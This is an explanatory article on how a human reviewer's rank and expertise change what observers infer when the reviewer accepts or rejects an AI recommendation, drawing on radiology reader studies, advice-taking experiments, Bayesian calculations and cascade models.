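# How a Human Reviewer's Seniority Changes the Way Others See an AI Recommendation

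## The question and the terms it needs

When a hospital or bank uses an AI system to recommend a decision, a human reviewer usually has to accept or reject the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Other people then learn the reviewer's verdict, which may change what they think of the recommendation, the system, or the reviewer. Researchers have not settled how much of that change depends on the reviewer's rank or skill. Most of the relevant evidence comes from medicine, where doctors already check AI output routinely and ranks are explicit.

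In a hypothetical case, detection software marks a small spot in the right lung on a chest CT scan as a possible nodule, a growth that is usually harmless but can be an early cancer. The radiologist on duty decides the spot is a blood vessel seen end-on and rejects the flag. Two weeks later, a lung physician opens the record and sees the flag and the rejection. The radiologist is a first-year resident (a doctor at the start of specialist training) in one version of the case and a specialist who has read chest scans for fifteen years in the other. The image, the flag and the wording of the rejection are the same in both versions.

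The software makes the recommendation, and the reviewer, here the radiologist, accepts or rejects it. An observer is anyone who learns of the reviewer's decision and forms a view from it. The lung physician is an observer, and a manager or juror could be one too. The patient bears the consequences and may also be an observer if the hospital releases the record online.

Whether the physician sees the flag depends on how the hospital stores it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a British consultation draft from 2026, proposes that the software finish before a human starts reading, and it leaves legal responsibility for the interpretation with the radiologist. Some systems burn their marks permanently into a copy of the image, so every later reader of that copy sees them. The College favours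 marks that users can switch off, so that trainees can form their own view first. In the ACR Bulletin, published by the American College of Radiology, radiologists at Emory University discussed whether to store AI results that a radiologist thinks are wrong, send them to the referring doctor, or show them to patients "just in case".

Disagreements of this kind are common. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared software output with radiologists' reports for 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 84% of them. That figure is high partly because it includes differences over a nodule's size or location, but 340 scans, about half, had discrepancies over nodules that called for action. A chest radiologist who reviewed the disputed scans sided with the original report in all but two. Because the study relied on a specialist's opinion as its standard and counted discrepancies between two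 outputs, not verdicts on flags, its results don't give the error rate of rejections in general.

### What an observer may revise

The lung physician could change her mind about three things: whether this flag is right, how far to trust the software in general, and how good the radiologist is. She can change her mind about one without changing it about the others. She might accept that the spot is a vessel and still trust the software as much as before, because she expects any nodule detector to mark a vessel now and then. Or she might suspect that the resident missed a nodule by rejecting the flag, and think less of the resident but not of the software.

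Radiologists are aware of the ambiguity. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reported that some audience members at a European Congress of Radiology discussion worried that a recorded disagreement with AI could count against them. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist on the panel, answered that trends matter more than single cases. He said that the software is at fault if a whole department keeps disagreeing with it, but if one radiologist is always the outlier, "then maybe you have a problem with that radiologist". That is sensible advice for a manager with a year of data, but the lung physician has only one case. The reviewer's rank is among the few clues she can use to judge whether the reviewer or the software is at fault.

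When reviewers disagree with an AI, they tend to favour their own judgment, whereas an outside observer has no personal stake in who is right. In *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, an interview study of AI in heart care, clinicians who found a discrepancy questioned the software before their own reading, because the technology was new.

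Many experiments measure only one of the three things. Two experiments from the same group measure trust in the human and trust in the AI separately. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser who sometimes missed an invalid course. The adviser's errors lowered trust in the adviser, but trust in an AI assistant did not rise when it visibly caught the error. The medical follow-up, *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), asked 166 people to imagine being patients while a technician scanned for blood clots. In the combined data from both studies, an expert's errors again lowered ratings of the expert but had comparatively little effect on trust in the AI.

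These results are good evidence that people's opinions of the human and of the machine can diverge. They are weaker evidence about the chest scan case, because in both experiments the AI corrected the human, whereas in the scan case the human overrules the AI. The procedure also always ended in a correct result, so participants never had to work out whether a disputed recommendation was right.

Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) set out to measure that last judgement in *Right, No Matter Why*. Their 300 participants rated health statements on a scale from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), read an AI verdict on each, and rated them again. The verdicts were wrong half the time. Even when a verdict said only "likely to be true" or "likely to be false", with no reason given, more than half of people moved their ratings towards it. But nobody reviewed the AI's verdicts before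 the participants saw them.

The distinction matters in practice because a lung physician may lose some general trust in the software and still order a second scan for this patient, or think the software excellent and still take no action on this flag.

### Seniority, expertise and authority

A reviewer's seniority, expertise and authority are easy to confuse. Seniority is formal rank, such as junior resident, senior resident or consultant, or length of service. Expertise is measured or credible skill at the task. Authority is the power to make decisions that stand and to reward or penalize other people.

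Suppose two radiologists disagree about the spot. One has spent twenty-five years in a general hospital, reading all kinds of scans, and now runs the department. The other is two years into her first permanent post, but she trained in chest imaging and reads lung scans every day. The head of department has more seniority and authority, but the younger radiologist probably has more expertise on lung nodules. If the physician wants to know whether the spot is a nodule, expertise matters, and seniority helps only to the extent that it reflects expertise. She can judge from their authority whose report will stand and what trouble she might face for challenging it. The physician could act on the senior radiologist's verdict while privately thinking the software was right, and an experiment that recorded only her actions would miss this.

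Studies often use job or years of service as a stand-in for skill, which can mislead. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four estimates, two of them geopolitical forecasts. The professionals made forecasts more often at work, but they gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

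*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinicians who use AI, reports that more experienced clinicians as a group trust AI advice less than juniors do, but that individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A specialist's rejection may therefore reflect a better look at the image, a lower opinion of software in general, or some of each, and the record doesn't show which because it contains only the verdict.

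### How experiments measure the pull of advice

Much of the evidence on rank comes from a laboratory method that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The "judge", an ordinary participant, estimates some quantity, receives an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. Researchers vary the label on the advice but keep the advice itself the same, so any difference in how far participants revise their estimates must come from the label.

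The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give a worked example in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*. A judge starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and ends at 155. She has moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight is 5/13, or about 0.38. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it, and researchers commonly trim such cases.

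People generally move too little toward the advice they receive. A judge who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer would on average do best to weight both opinions equally, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues put the usual weight at 0.30 to 0.35, and Himmelstein and Budescu put it at 0.2 to 0.3. This tendency is called egocentric discounting. It is weaker when the judge thinks the adviser is an expert, which is one reason to expect rank to matter.

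The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. A mean of 0.38 might come from a group in which everyone moves a little over a third of the way towards the advice, or from one in which most people ignore it and the rest adopt it fully. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking as a choice to decline, adopt or compromise. The difference between these patterns matters considerably for the chest scan, because a physician either orders a follow-up or does not.

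The method needs some adjustment to fit the scan example. The physician has two advisers, the software and the radiologist, who contradict each other, and neither gives her a number. An experimenter could ask her how likely the spot is to be a nodule after she sees the flag and again after she reads the rejection, and could vary the radiologist's rank between participants. This would measure her belief about this flag, but her trust in the software and her opinion of the radiologist would need separate questions.

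### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good human advice. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported a narrower finding. In its first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. Some first saw a statistical model make fifteen predictions, along with the true outcomes; others saw only their own results, or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its results, and therefore its mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform them. Confidence in the model was 2.49 on a five-point scale among people who saw only its results, compared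 with 3.04 among those who saw no results. Seeing human errors reduced confidence in the human much less.

This doesn't establish that a rejection will put the physician off the software in the scan example, because the participants saw the model's predictions next to the truth, while the physician sees only a colleague's claim that the software was wrong. She will think the software made an error only if she believes the colleague, and the colleague's rank could affect whether she does.

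Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg and colleagues, is the opposite tendency. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 with the algorithm label and about 154 with the other. This result is compatible with the aversion experiments because the participants in the photograph task had not seen the algorithm fail. Participants in the aversion experiments also mostly preferred the model or were indifferent before they had seen any results.

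Later researchers have tried to identify when each tendency appears. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies, covering some 82,000 reactions, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. Medical diagnosis tends not to meet the second condition. Another analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but bystanders who only evaluated the advice showed no significant preference. The lung physician must act on the record, but a colleague who hears about the case over lunch need not, so findings about one kind of observer may not apply to the other.

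Automation bias means following a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from earlier work, in which machine cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias includes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka put students through a flight simulation with an imperfect automated aid and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

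*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that incorrect advice misled even physicians with training in AI, but considers this evidence limited. Automation bias mostly concerns the reviewer, but it also matters to the observer. If the radiologist accepts flags out of habit, her acceptance gives the observer little evidence beyond the flag itself.

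### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

Aversion, appreciation and automation bias all describe how one person responds to a machine. In the scan case, a second person judges the machine through the first person's response. Direct evidence on this is scarce, and no published experiment appears to vary both the reviewer's rank and the verdict and then measure what observers think of the AI's advice. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review of research on trust, comes fairly close. It cites three studies in which patients trusted an AI system more when their clinical team endorsed it. But that finding concerns the team as a whole, and it covers only endorsement, not rejection.

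Answering this question requires several kinds of indirect evidence, each covering part of it. The table includes vignette experiments, in which people react to randomly varied versions of a short written scenario.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probability theory | How far a rejection should move an observer who knows the reviewer's record | How far real observers move |
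| Reader studies, in which doctors judge images with AI advice | How often junior and senior doctors are right to reject | Whether anyone else notices the difference |
| Experiments on advisers' titles and other people's verdicts | Whether a title or a visible verdict changes the weight people give to advice | Whether the same happens when a reviewer rejects an AI recommendation |
| Vignette experiments with patients and the public | How lay people react to a doctor who uses or overrules AI | Whether colleagues with medical training react alike |
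| Experiments with jurors and clinicians | How a verdict on AI advice affects blame and professional reputation | Whether belief in the advice changes too |
| Studies of hierarchy in clinical teams | Whether people challenge a senior decision | Whether those who stay silent agree |

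## What a reviewer's verdict should tell an observer in theory

The lung physician can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much a verdict should change the probability that a recommendation is right. The calculation requires three numbers: the share of recommendations that are wrong (e), the share of wrong recommendations that this reviewer rejects (w), and the share of right recommendations that this reviewer rejects (r).

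Of everything the reviewer sees, she correctly rejects a share e × w and mistakenly rejects a share (1 − e) × r. The chance that a rejected recommendation was wrong is her correct rejections divided by all her rejections:

chance of AI error after a rejection = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

The same count for the recommendations she lets through gives:

chance of AI error after an acceptance = e × (1 − w) / (e × (1 − w) + (1 − e) × (1 − r))

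In an invented example, a specialist and a junior reviewer each review 10,000 AI recommendations, of which 500 (5%) are wrong. The specialist rejects 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. The junior reviewer rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones.

| | Specialist | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rejections (out of 500) | 300 | 200 |
| Mistaken rejections (out of 9,500) | 475 | 1,900 |
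| Chance of AI error after a rejection | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of AI error after an acceptance | 2.2% | 3.8% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before any verdict, the odds of an AI error are 1 to 19. A rejection multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, w divided by r, which is how many times as often the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations as right ones. The specialist's ratio is 12, so the odds become 12 to 19, a 39% probability of error. The junior's ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 19, or about 10%.

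The formula doesn't include rank, so the verdict of a head of department who rejects 40% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones deserves the same weight as the junior's. Rank helps only an observer who doesn't know the two rates and must guess them. The junior's rejection is weak evidence here mostly because she rejects too many right recommendations. If she cut those mistaken rejections from 20% to 5% and caught no more errors than before, her rejection would imply a 30% chance of AI error. If she instead caught as many errors as the specialist but still rejected 20% of right recommendations, the chance would be only 14%.

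Rejections move the physician's belief further than acceptances because they are rarer. Averaged over all the verdicts she might read, her estimate of the chance of error must equal the 5% she started with, so a rare verdict has to move it more than a common one. The specialist accepts about twelve times as often as she rejects. Her rejection raises the physician's estimate by 34 percentage points, and her acceptance lowers it by less than 3. If a reviewer rejected most of what she saw, her acceptances would move belief further.

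Even after the specialist's rejection, though, the software is more likely right than wrong. If the hospital let all her verdicts stand, 6.75% of final decisions would be wrong, compared with 5% without any review. Her rejection is therefore a good reason to look again, but not to drop the flag unless acting on a false flag does much more harm than ignoring a true one. This conclusion depends heavily on the software's 5% error rate. If half the flags were wrong, as can happen with a detector set to miss as little as possible, the chance that a rejected flag was wrong would be 92% if the specialist rejected it and 67% if the junior did.

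### Where the simple model breaks

The formula works only if its rejection rates were measured under the same working conditions as the verdict. A radiologist who has seen the AI's flag reads a scan differently from one who hasn't. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, a 2022 experiment on algorithmic advice, participants without advice gave a risk score of zero in 10.5% of their predictions. Those who got advice on every case almost stopped using that score, which the algorithm never gave. Withholding the AI's output in risky cases doesn't restore unaided behaviour either. Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that clinicians undertreated patients more often when they learned that an AI had withheld its prediction. So an observer can't put a doctor's unaided accuracy into the formula.

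Seeing the flag first can make the specialist's rejection more informative and her acceptance less so. Suppose it makes her more compliant, so that she rejects 30% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones. The likelihood ratio for her rejection rises to 15, and a rejection now implies a 44% chance of error. Her acceptance lowers the chance of error only from 5% to 3.6%.

Errors that the AI and its reviewers share mislead an observer most when the observer combines several verdicts. If two specialists accept a flag and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the flag is wrong falls to about 0.9%. But the 40% of AI errors that the first specialist misses may be ones that every specialist would miss, such as a vessel that looks just like a nodule from every angle. In that case the second acceptance adds no information and the chance stays at 2.2%, although the record looks the same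 to the observer.

How much weight a verdict deserves also depends on what the reviewer knows about the patient that the software doesn't. A radiologist may reject the flag because she has found a ten-year-old scan, which the software never received, showing the same spot at the same size. That rejection deserves far more weight than her average one. Or she may reject the recommended follow-up because the patient is dying of something else and doesn't want it, in which case her verdict is no evidence about whether the spot is a nodule.

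Lastly, the rates may depend on the consequences a reviewer faces for rejecting a recommendation. Suppose a junior expects trouble if she wrongly overrules the software, so she rejects only when she is very sure. If she rejects 10% of wrong recommendations and 0.5% of right ones, her likelihood ratio is 20. Her rejection then implies a 51% chance of AI error, which makes it stronger evidence than the specialist's, while her acceptance barely changes the estimate. An observer who treats her rejection as weaker evidence because she is junior is therefore mistaken. Whether real juniors behave this way is an empirical question, and a timid junior may just reject less often without becoming any more accurate.

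### Cascades, and whether juniors should speak first

In a hospital, the observer often becomes the next reviewer, and her verdict goes into the record for someone else to read. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how later decisions in such a chain can stop adding information even though everyone reasons correctly.

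In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private impression that is right with the same known probability, and each sees earlier decisions but not the impressions behind them. The first person follows her own impression. The second follows hers if it matches the first decision, and otherwise tosses a coin because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. If the first two decisions agree, the third person should copy them even when her own impression points the other way. Later people then cannot infer her impression from her decision, so the fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that, a pattern called an informational cascade. When impressions are right 75% of the time, a long sequence of people settles on the wrong answer about 19% of the time, although pooling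 their impressions would almost certainly give the right one.

Cascades are also fragile, because a thousand people who agree may be relying on the evidence of only two. A single public finding, even one somewhat weaker than one person's impression, can be enough to make people rely on their own impressions again. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest tonsillectomy as a possible medical case. In 1938, doctors in some English regions performed it at half the national rate and others at three times that rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. Cascades would produce that pattern, but so would a few influential teachers.

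Differences in skill leave a group worse off if the best-informed person goes first, because everyone after her copies her and the group ends up with only her information. If the first person is even slightly more accurate than the others, the second defers to her. If she is slightly less accurate, the second person uses their own impression, and later people have more information to use. The paper therefore suggests that it may be desirable for people to decide in reverse order of accuracy, and that a patient seeking a second opinion might do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

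Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, trace the idea that junior members should speak first to the Talmud's rule for judges in capital cases, and show that it often fails. Their experts don't know how able they are and want only to look well informed once the truth comes out. An expert whose impression contradicts a strong existing belief will conclude that she is probably wrong and say what everyone expects. An expert who is right with probability a speaks honestly only while the current belief lies between 1 − a and a. If everyone knows that the software is right 95% of the time, a reviewer of this kind who is right 90% of the time will never reject anything.

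With two experts and an evenly balanced question, letting the junior speak first brings out both opinions. With four experts, speaking from least to most accurate can fail, as the paper's example shows. The experts' accuracies are about 62%, 64%, 74% and 83%, and the first three privately favour "yes" while the best privately favours "no". Their combined evidence favours "yes" by 5 to 3. If they speak from least to most accurate, the first two say "yes", which gives odds of 3 to 1. The third expert's own evidence is worth only 2.8 to 1, so she would say "yes" whatever she privately thought, and the listeners learn nothing from her. The best expert then says "no", which counts 5 to 1 the other way, and the group wrongly decides on "no". The right order puts the best expert third. After her "no", the remaining expert's answer depends on her own evidence, so her "yes" tells the listeners what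 she privately thinks.

For some groups of five, no speaking order works. When the experts are nearly equal, any two who agree outweigh any single one. Once the first two speakers agree, the rest follow them, and the group decides wrongly whenever the last three privately disagreed. Having everyone give their opinions at the same time solves the problem if the question starts out evenly balanced, since everyone then has reason to be honest.

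An AI recommendation changes that balance before any human speaks, and this can reverse the advice. Suppose people believe a flag is 70% likely to be right, the junior is right 65% of the time and the senior 80%. If the junior goes first, she endorses the flag whatever she sees, because it is still more likely right than wrong even if her own impression contradicts it. Others therefore can't learn what she saw. If the senior goes first and rejects the flag, belief in it drops to 37%, and the junior can then say honestly what she saw. If she sees a nodule, belief rises to 52% and the decision changes. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a thesis that studies a similar model with two experts, concludes that seniors-first generally does better than juniors-first, and that letting the experts choose when to speak does better still.

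Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that when experts do know their own ability, a second speaker who contradicts the first is more likely to have strong information, because weaker experts sometimes hide their doubts. That supports taking a reluctant junior's rejection seriously. One reason not to use any of these results as a rule for hospitals is that the models assume everyone knows everyone else's accuracy. A department that has people speak in order of rank may not be ordering them by accuracy.

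### Recommendations that nobody checks

An observer could learn a reviewer's two rejection rates from experience if she found out afterwards which recommendations were right, but often she can't find out. When a radiologist rejects a flag and nobody orders another scan, it may not become clear for years, if ever, whether the flag was right.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan model how a doctor who doesn't know whether a machine is better or worse than she is revises her opinion of it. In each case, she uses her own reading and the machine's advice to decide whether to do a biopsy. She updates her opinion by Bayes' rule, without any prejudice against machines, but she sees the truth only when she does the biopsy. If the machine recommends a biopsy and she overrules it, she doesn't find out whether it was right.

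Suppose the machine is better than the doctor and the disease is rare. While she trusts the machine, she does a biopsy only when it recommends one. Many of these biopsies find nothing, and each false alarm lowers her opinion of the machine. She doesn't see when it was right to recommend against a biopsy, because those patients are never tested. Eventually she goes back to her own judgement and does some biopsies that the machine recommended against. The results show her how good its advice was, so she trusts it again and the cycle repeats. In the model, she never settles on a view. If the machine is worse than she is and the disease is common, she may permanently believe that it is better, because she sees the cases it catches but not the ones it misses. A doctor who made every decision from her own reading, and then compared the machine's advice with the biopsy results, would eventually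 learn which of them was better.

The model has one doctor and no ranks, but the same problem could distort what observers believe about reviewers. Suppose the department in the invented example rechecks every rejection by the junior and none by the specialist. It finds that 1,900 of the junior's 2,100 rejections were mistaken. It doesn't discover the specialist's 475 mistaken rejections, so observers see no evidence against her reputation. A manager who counted all 775 of her rejections as AI errors would put the software's error rate at 7.75% instead of 5%. Seniority would then affect opinions of the AI because people check seniors less, apart from any difference in skill.

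Laboratory studies rarely include this kind of learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human decisions with AI, only six of which told participants how their decisions had turned out. Participants in the other studies had no way to learn how good the AI or they themselves were, so their reactions are weak evidence of what a colleague who has seen years of outcomes would believe.

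### Disagreements without an error

Everything above assumes that a recommendation is either right or wrong. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue that many medical disagreements aren't like that. In their invented case, a 75-year-old patient has a small clot in a lung artery, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An AI system that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the experienced Dr. Parker prefers close monitoring without drugs. The clot's existence is not in dispute, but the evidence on treating clots this small is mixed.

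Pozzi and colleagues criticise three ways of settling the disagreement. Deferring to the AI ignores what Parker knows from talking to the patient, who is afraid of another bleed. A general right to overrule, which many guidelines and the EU's AI Act contain, doesn't help her decide when to use it. Asking a second doctor takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and could add a third opinion. They say all three wrongly treat disagreement as something to eliminate by finding out who has authority. They would instead ask whether it comes from different evidence, different weights on the same evidence, or different values. Parker might respond to the AI by choosing a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had proposed. They conclude that no standard protocol can cover every case.

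Much of this is compatible with Bayes' rule. They object to treating anyone's word as a reason to stop considering other evidence. A Bayesian observer doesn't do that, because even a specialist's rejection only multiplies the odds. Differences in evidence are the private-information problem again. They also warn about "false confirmation", a term from Rosenbacke and colleagues for cases where the doctor and the AI agree and are both wrong. In the invented example, this happens in 200 of the specialist's 9,225 acceptances and 300 of the junior's 7,900.

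Contrary to what they say, demanding an explanation only when doctor and AI disagree can be warranted even if an observer doesn't know which is right. The specialist's rejections make up under 8% of her cases and contain 60% of the AI's errors, so a department with time to recheck only some cases should start there. Their objection has more force when the reviewer is the junior, because most of the AI's errors are then among the recommendations she accepted.

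Bayes' rule is much less useful for the dispute over values. If Parker and the AI agree about the clot but differ over how much risk of bleeding is acceptable, there may be no fact that would make the recommendation an error, and so no error rate to start from. A colleague who reads only "rejected" in the record might wrongly lower her opinion of the system's scan reading, which Parker never questioned. Parker's seniority would make that mistake more likely, even though long experience of reading scans gives Parker no special knowledge of which risks this patient would rather run. The theory fits the chest scan better because the spot either is a nodule or isn't. For treatment advice, an observer needs the reviewer's reason as well as the verdict to tell whether she should change her opinion of the AI.

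## Reader studies of how often junior and senior rejections are right

The lung physician probably doesn't know the radiologist's two rejection rates, but reader studies give rough estimates for doctors of different ranks. In these studies, clinicians judge the same cases with and without an AI's output, and researchers compare their answers with a diagnosis established by biopsy, follow-up or an expert panel. The comparison shows how much weight a senior doctor's rejection deserves, but not whether colleagues give it that much.

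### Ear images read by professors and residents

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, compared 3 professors of otology (ear medicine), 5 senior residents and 5 junior residents at a hospital in Seoul. Each looked at 100 endoscope images and decided whether the eardrum had a hole, had fluid behind it, or had neither. Three months later they judged the same images in a new order, this time with the AI's diagnosis on screen as a plain label. The AI diagnosed 95 of the 100 images correctly. Professors were right 79% of the time without the AI and 90% with it, senior residents 65% and 94%, and junior residents 54% and 87%.

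Yi and colleagues count a rejection when a clinician's unaided diagnosis differed from the AI's and the second diagnosis still did.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 26 | 30 | 48 |
| Rejections that were right | 11 (42%) | 14 (47%) | 8 (17%) |
| Correct rejections as a share of AI errors | 11 of 15 (73%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Other rejections as a share of right AI answers | 15 of 285 (5.3%) | 16 of 475 (3.4%) | 40 of 475 (8.4%) |
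| Approximate likelihood ratio | 14 | 17 | 4 |

The first two rows are published counts, and the rest are estimates from them. The AI was wrong about 5 images, so the 3 professors saw 15 wrong answers in total and each group of 5 residents saw 25. The estimates assume that every mistaken rejection was of a right answer. This is only approximately true, because a reader can replace one wrong diagnosis with another, but the study's other counts imply that this happened in at most 7 of the 71 cases.

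The definition of a rejection makes more difference. In 33 readings, a clinician working unaided gave the same right answer as the AI, then gave a wrong one three months later with the AI's right answer on screen. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary inconsistency and leave them out. But the lung physician sees only the AI's output and the final report, so these changes would look to her like any other rejection. Including them lowers the ratios to about 8 for professors, 12 for senior residents and 3 for juniors.

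By either measure, a senior resident's rejection was at least as reliable as a professor's. The professors caught a larger share of the AI's errors but rejected more of its right answers. The big gap was between senior and junior residents, so the reliability of a rejection doesn't rise steadily with rank.

The sample is tiny, though. All the AI's errors are on the same five images, and a different five might have favoured the professors. The rejections aren't independent of each other, but even if they were, the 95% confidence intervals for the share that were right would run from 26% to 61% for professors, 30% to 64% for senior residents and 9% to 30% for juniors. That is some evidence that juniors' rejections were right less often, but no evidence for ranking professors against senior residents. Everyone also did the unaided reading first, so learning or memory may have changed some answers.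 The clinicians typically spent three seconds on an image, which is too little time for a professor to reach a considered disagreement.

An observer could learn much less from an acceptance than from a rejection. When clinicians gave up their own diagnosis for the AI's, professors were right in 96% of cases, senior residents in 97% and juniors in 95%. The AI alone was right in 95% of cases.

As in the invented example, the share of rejections that are right depends on how often the AI errs, so the 42% and 17% don't carry over to other systems. The share was much higher in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones. At least five radiologists contradicted the software on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. This is partly because five radiologists who agree are more likely to be right than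 one, but the software had also missed many fractures, which account for 52 of the 76.

### Mammograms and the direction of the disagreement

In a larger study, radiologists' accuracy when they disagreed with the AI rose more steadily with rank. For *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 4 consultants, 4 senior residents and 9 junior residents in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read them all without AI, then again a month later with the AI's risk scores and a heatmap of suspicious areas. When they disagreed with the AI, the consultants were right in 145 of 319 readings (45%), the senior residents in 142 of 380 (37%) and the junior residents in 278 of 838 (33%).

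These disagreements count as rejections only if the radiologists had seen the AI's advice. The paper doesn't say whether they come from the readings with AI or without it, but the published accuracy figures show that they come from the readings with AI. The AI must have made the same number of errors whichever group of radiologists was reading, and only the accuracies with AI give the same number for all three groups, 74 errors (51 missed cancers and 23 false alarms). Consultants correctly contradicted 49% of the AI's errors, senior residents 48% and juniors 42%, and they wrongly contradicted 10%, 14% and 15% of its right answers. A contradiction was therefore about 4.8 times as likely when the AI was wrong as when it was right for consultants, 3.4 times for senior residents and 2.9 times for juniors.

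These averages combine two kinds of disagreement that an observer should treat differently. A radiologist can dismiss a cancer the AI flagged, or report one it didn't.

| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed an AI flag and was right | 79 of 236 (33%) | 82 of 297 (28%) | 181 of 683 (27%) |
| Likelihood ratio for dismissing a flag | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Reported a cancer the AI had not flagged and was right | 66 of 83 (80%) | 60 of 83 (72%) | 97 of 155 (63%) |
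| Likelihood ratio for reporting an unflagged cancer | 17 | 12 | 7 |

At every rank, reporting an unflagged cancer was much stronger evidence of an AI error than dismissing a flag, and it also showed the largest difference between ranks. The ranks were closer when readers dismissed a flag, as the radiologist does in the chest scan case. All three groups dismissed between 86% and 89% of the false flags. Consultants did better because they dismissed fewer true flags, 20% compared with 27% for senior residents and 28% for juniors.

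Half the women in this study had cancer, whereas most women who attend screening don't. If one woman in a hundred had cancer and the error rates stayed the same, more than nine in ten of the AI's flags would be false before anyone reviewed them. A dismissed flag would have about a 2.0% chance of marking a real cancer if a consultant had dismissed it, and 2.7% if a junior had. That difference might matter to a hospital over thousands of scans, but a physician looking at one record would learn very little from the reviewer's rank.

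The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, since radiologists who see few cancers may dismiss flags more readily. Some of the apparent rejections may also come from radiologists who took the AI's score seriously but used a different cut-off. The AI gave a score from 0% to 100%, which Goh and colleagues turned into a yes or no with a cut-off they chose, while the radiologists had several available. None of the radiologists had read mammograms with AI before.

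### Resistance to wrong advice

Experienced doctors' rejections may be right more often because they read images better or because wrong suggestions influence them less. Experiments with planted errors suggest that this weaker influence matters a good deal.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 eardrum images to 259 Swedish family doctors, trainees and medical students, first without advice and then with invented AI diagnoses, of which 18 were right and three were wrong. When the AI diagnosis was wrong, students gave the right answer 17% of the time, doctors with up to five years' experience 24%, those with six to ten years 27%, and those with eleven or more 36%. When it was right, the same groups answered wrongly 17%, 19%, 17% and 13% of the time. Dividing the first set of figures by the second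 gives ratios of roughly 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.8. A ratio of 1 means that a student's disagreement with the AI gave an observer no information about whether the AI was wrong.

Three images are weak evidence for this, and they were hard ones. Even the most experienced doctors got them right only 56% of the time without advice. Experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not prevent it, since this group's accuracy on the three images fell to 36% once the suggestions appeared. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors.

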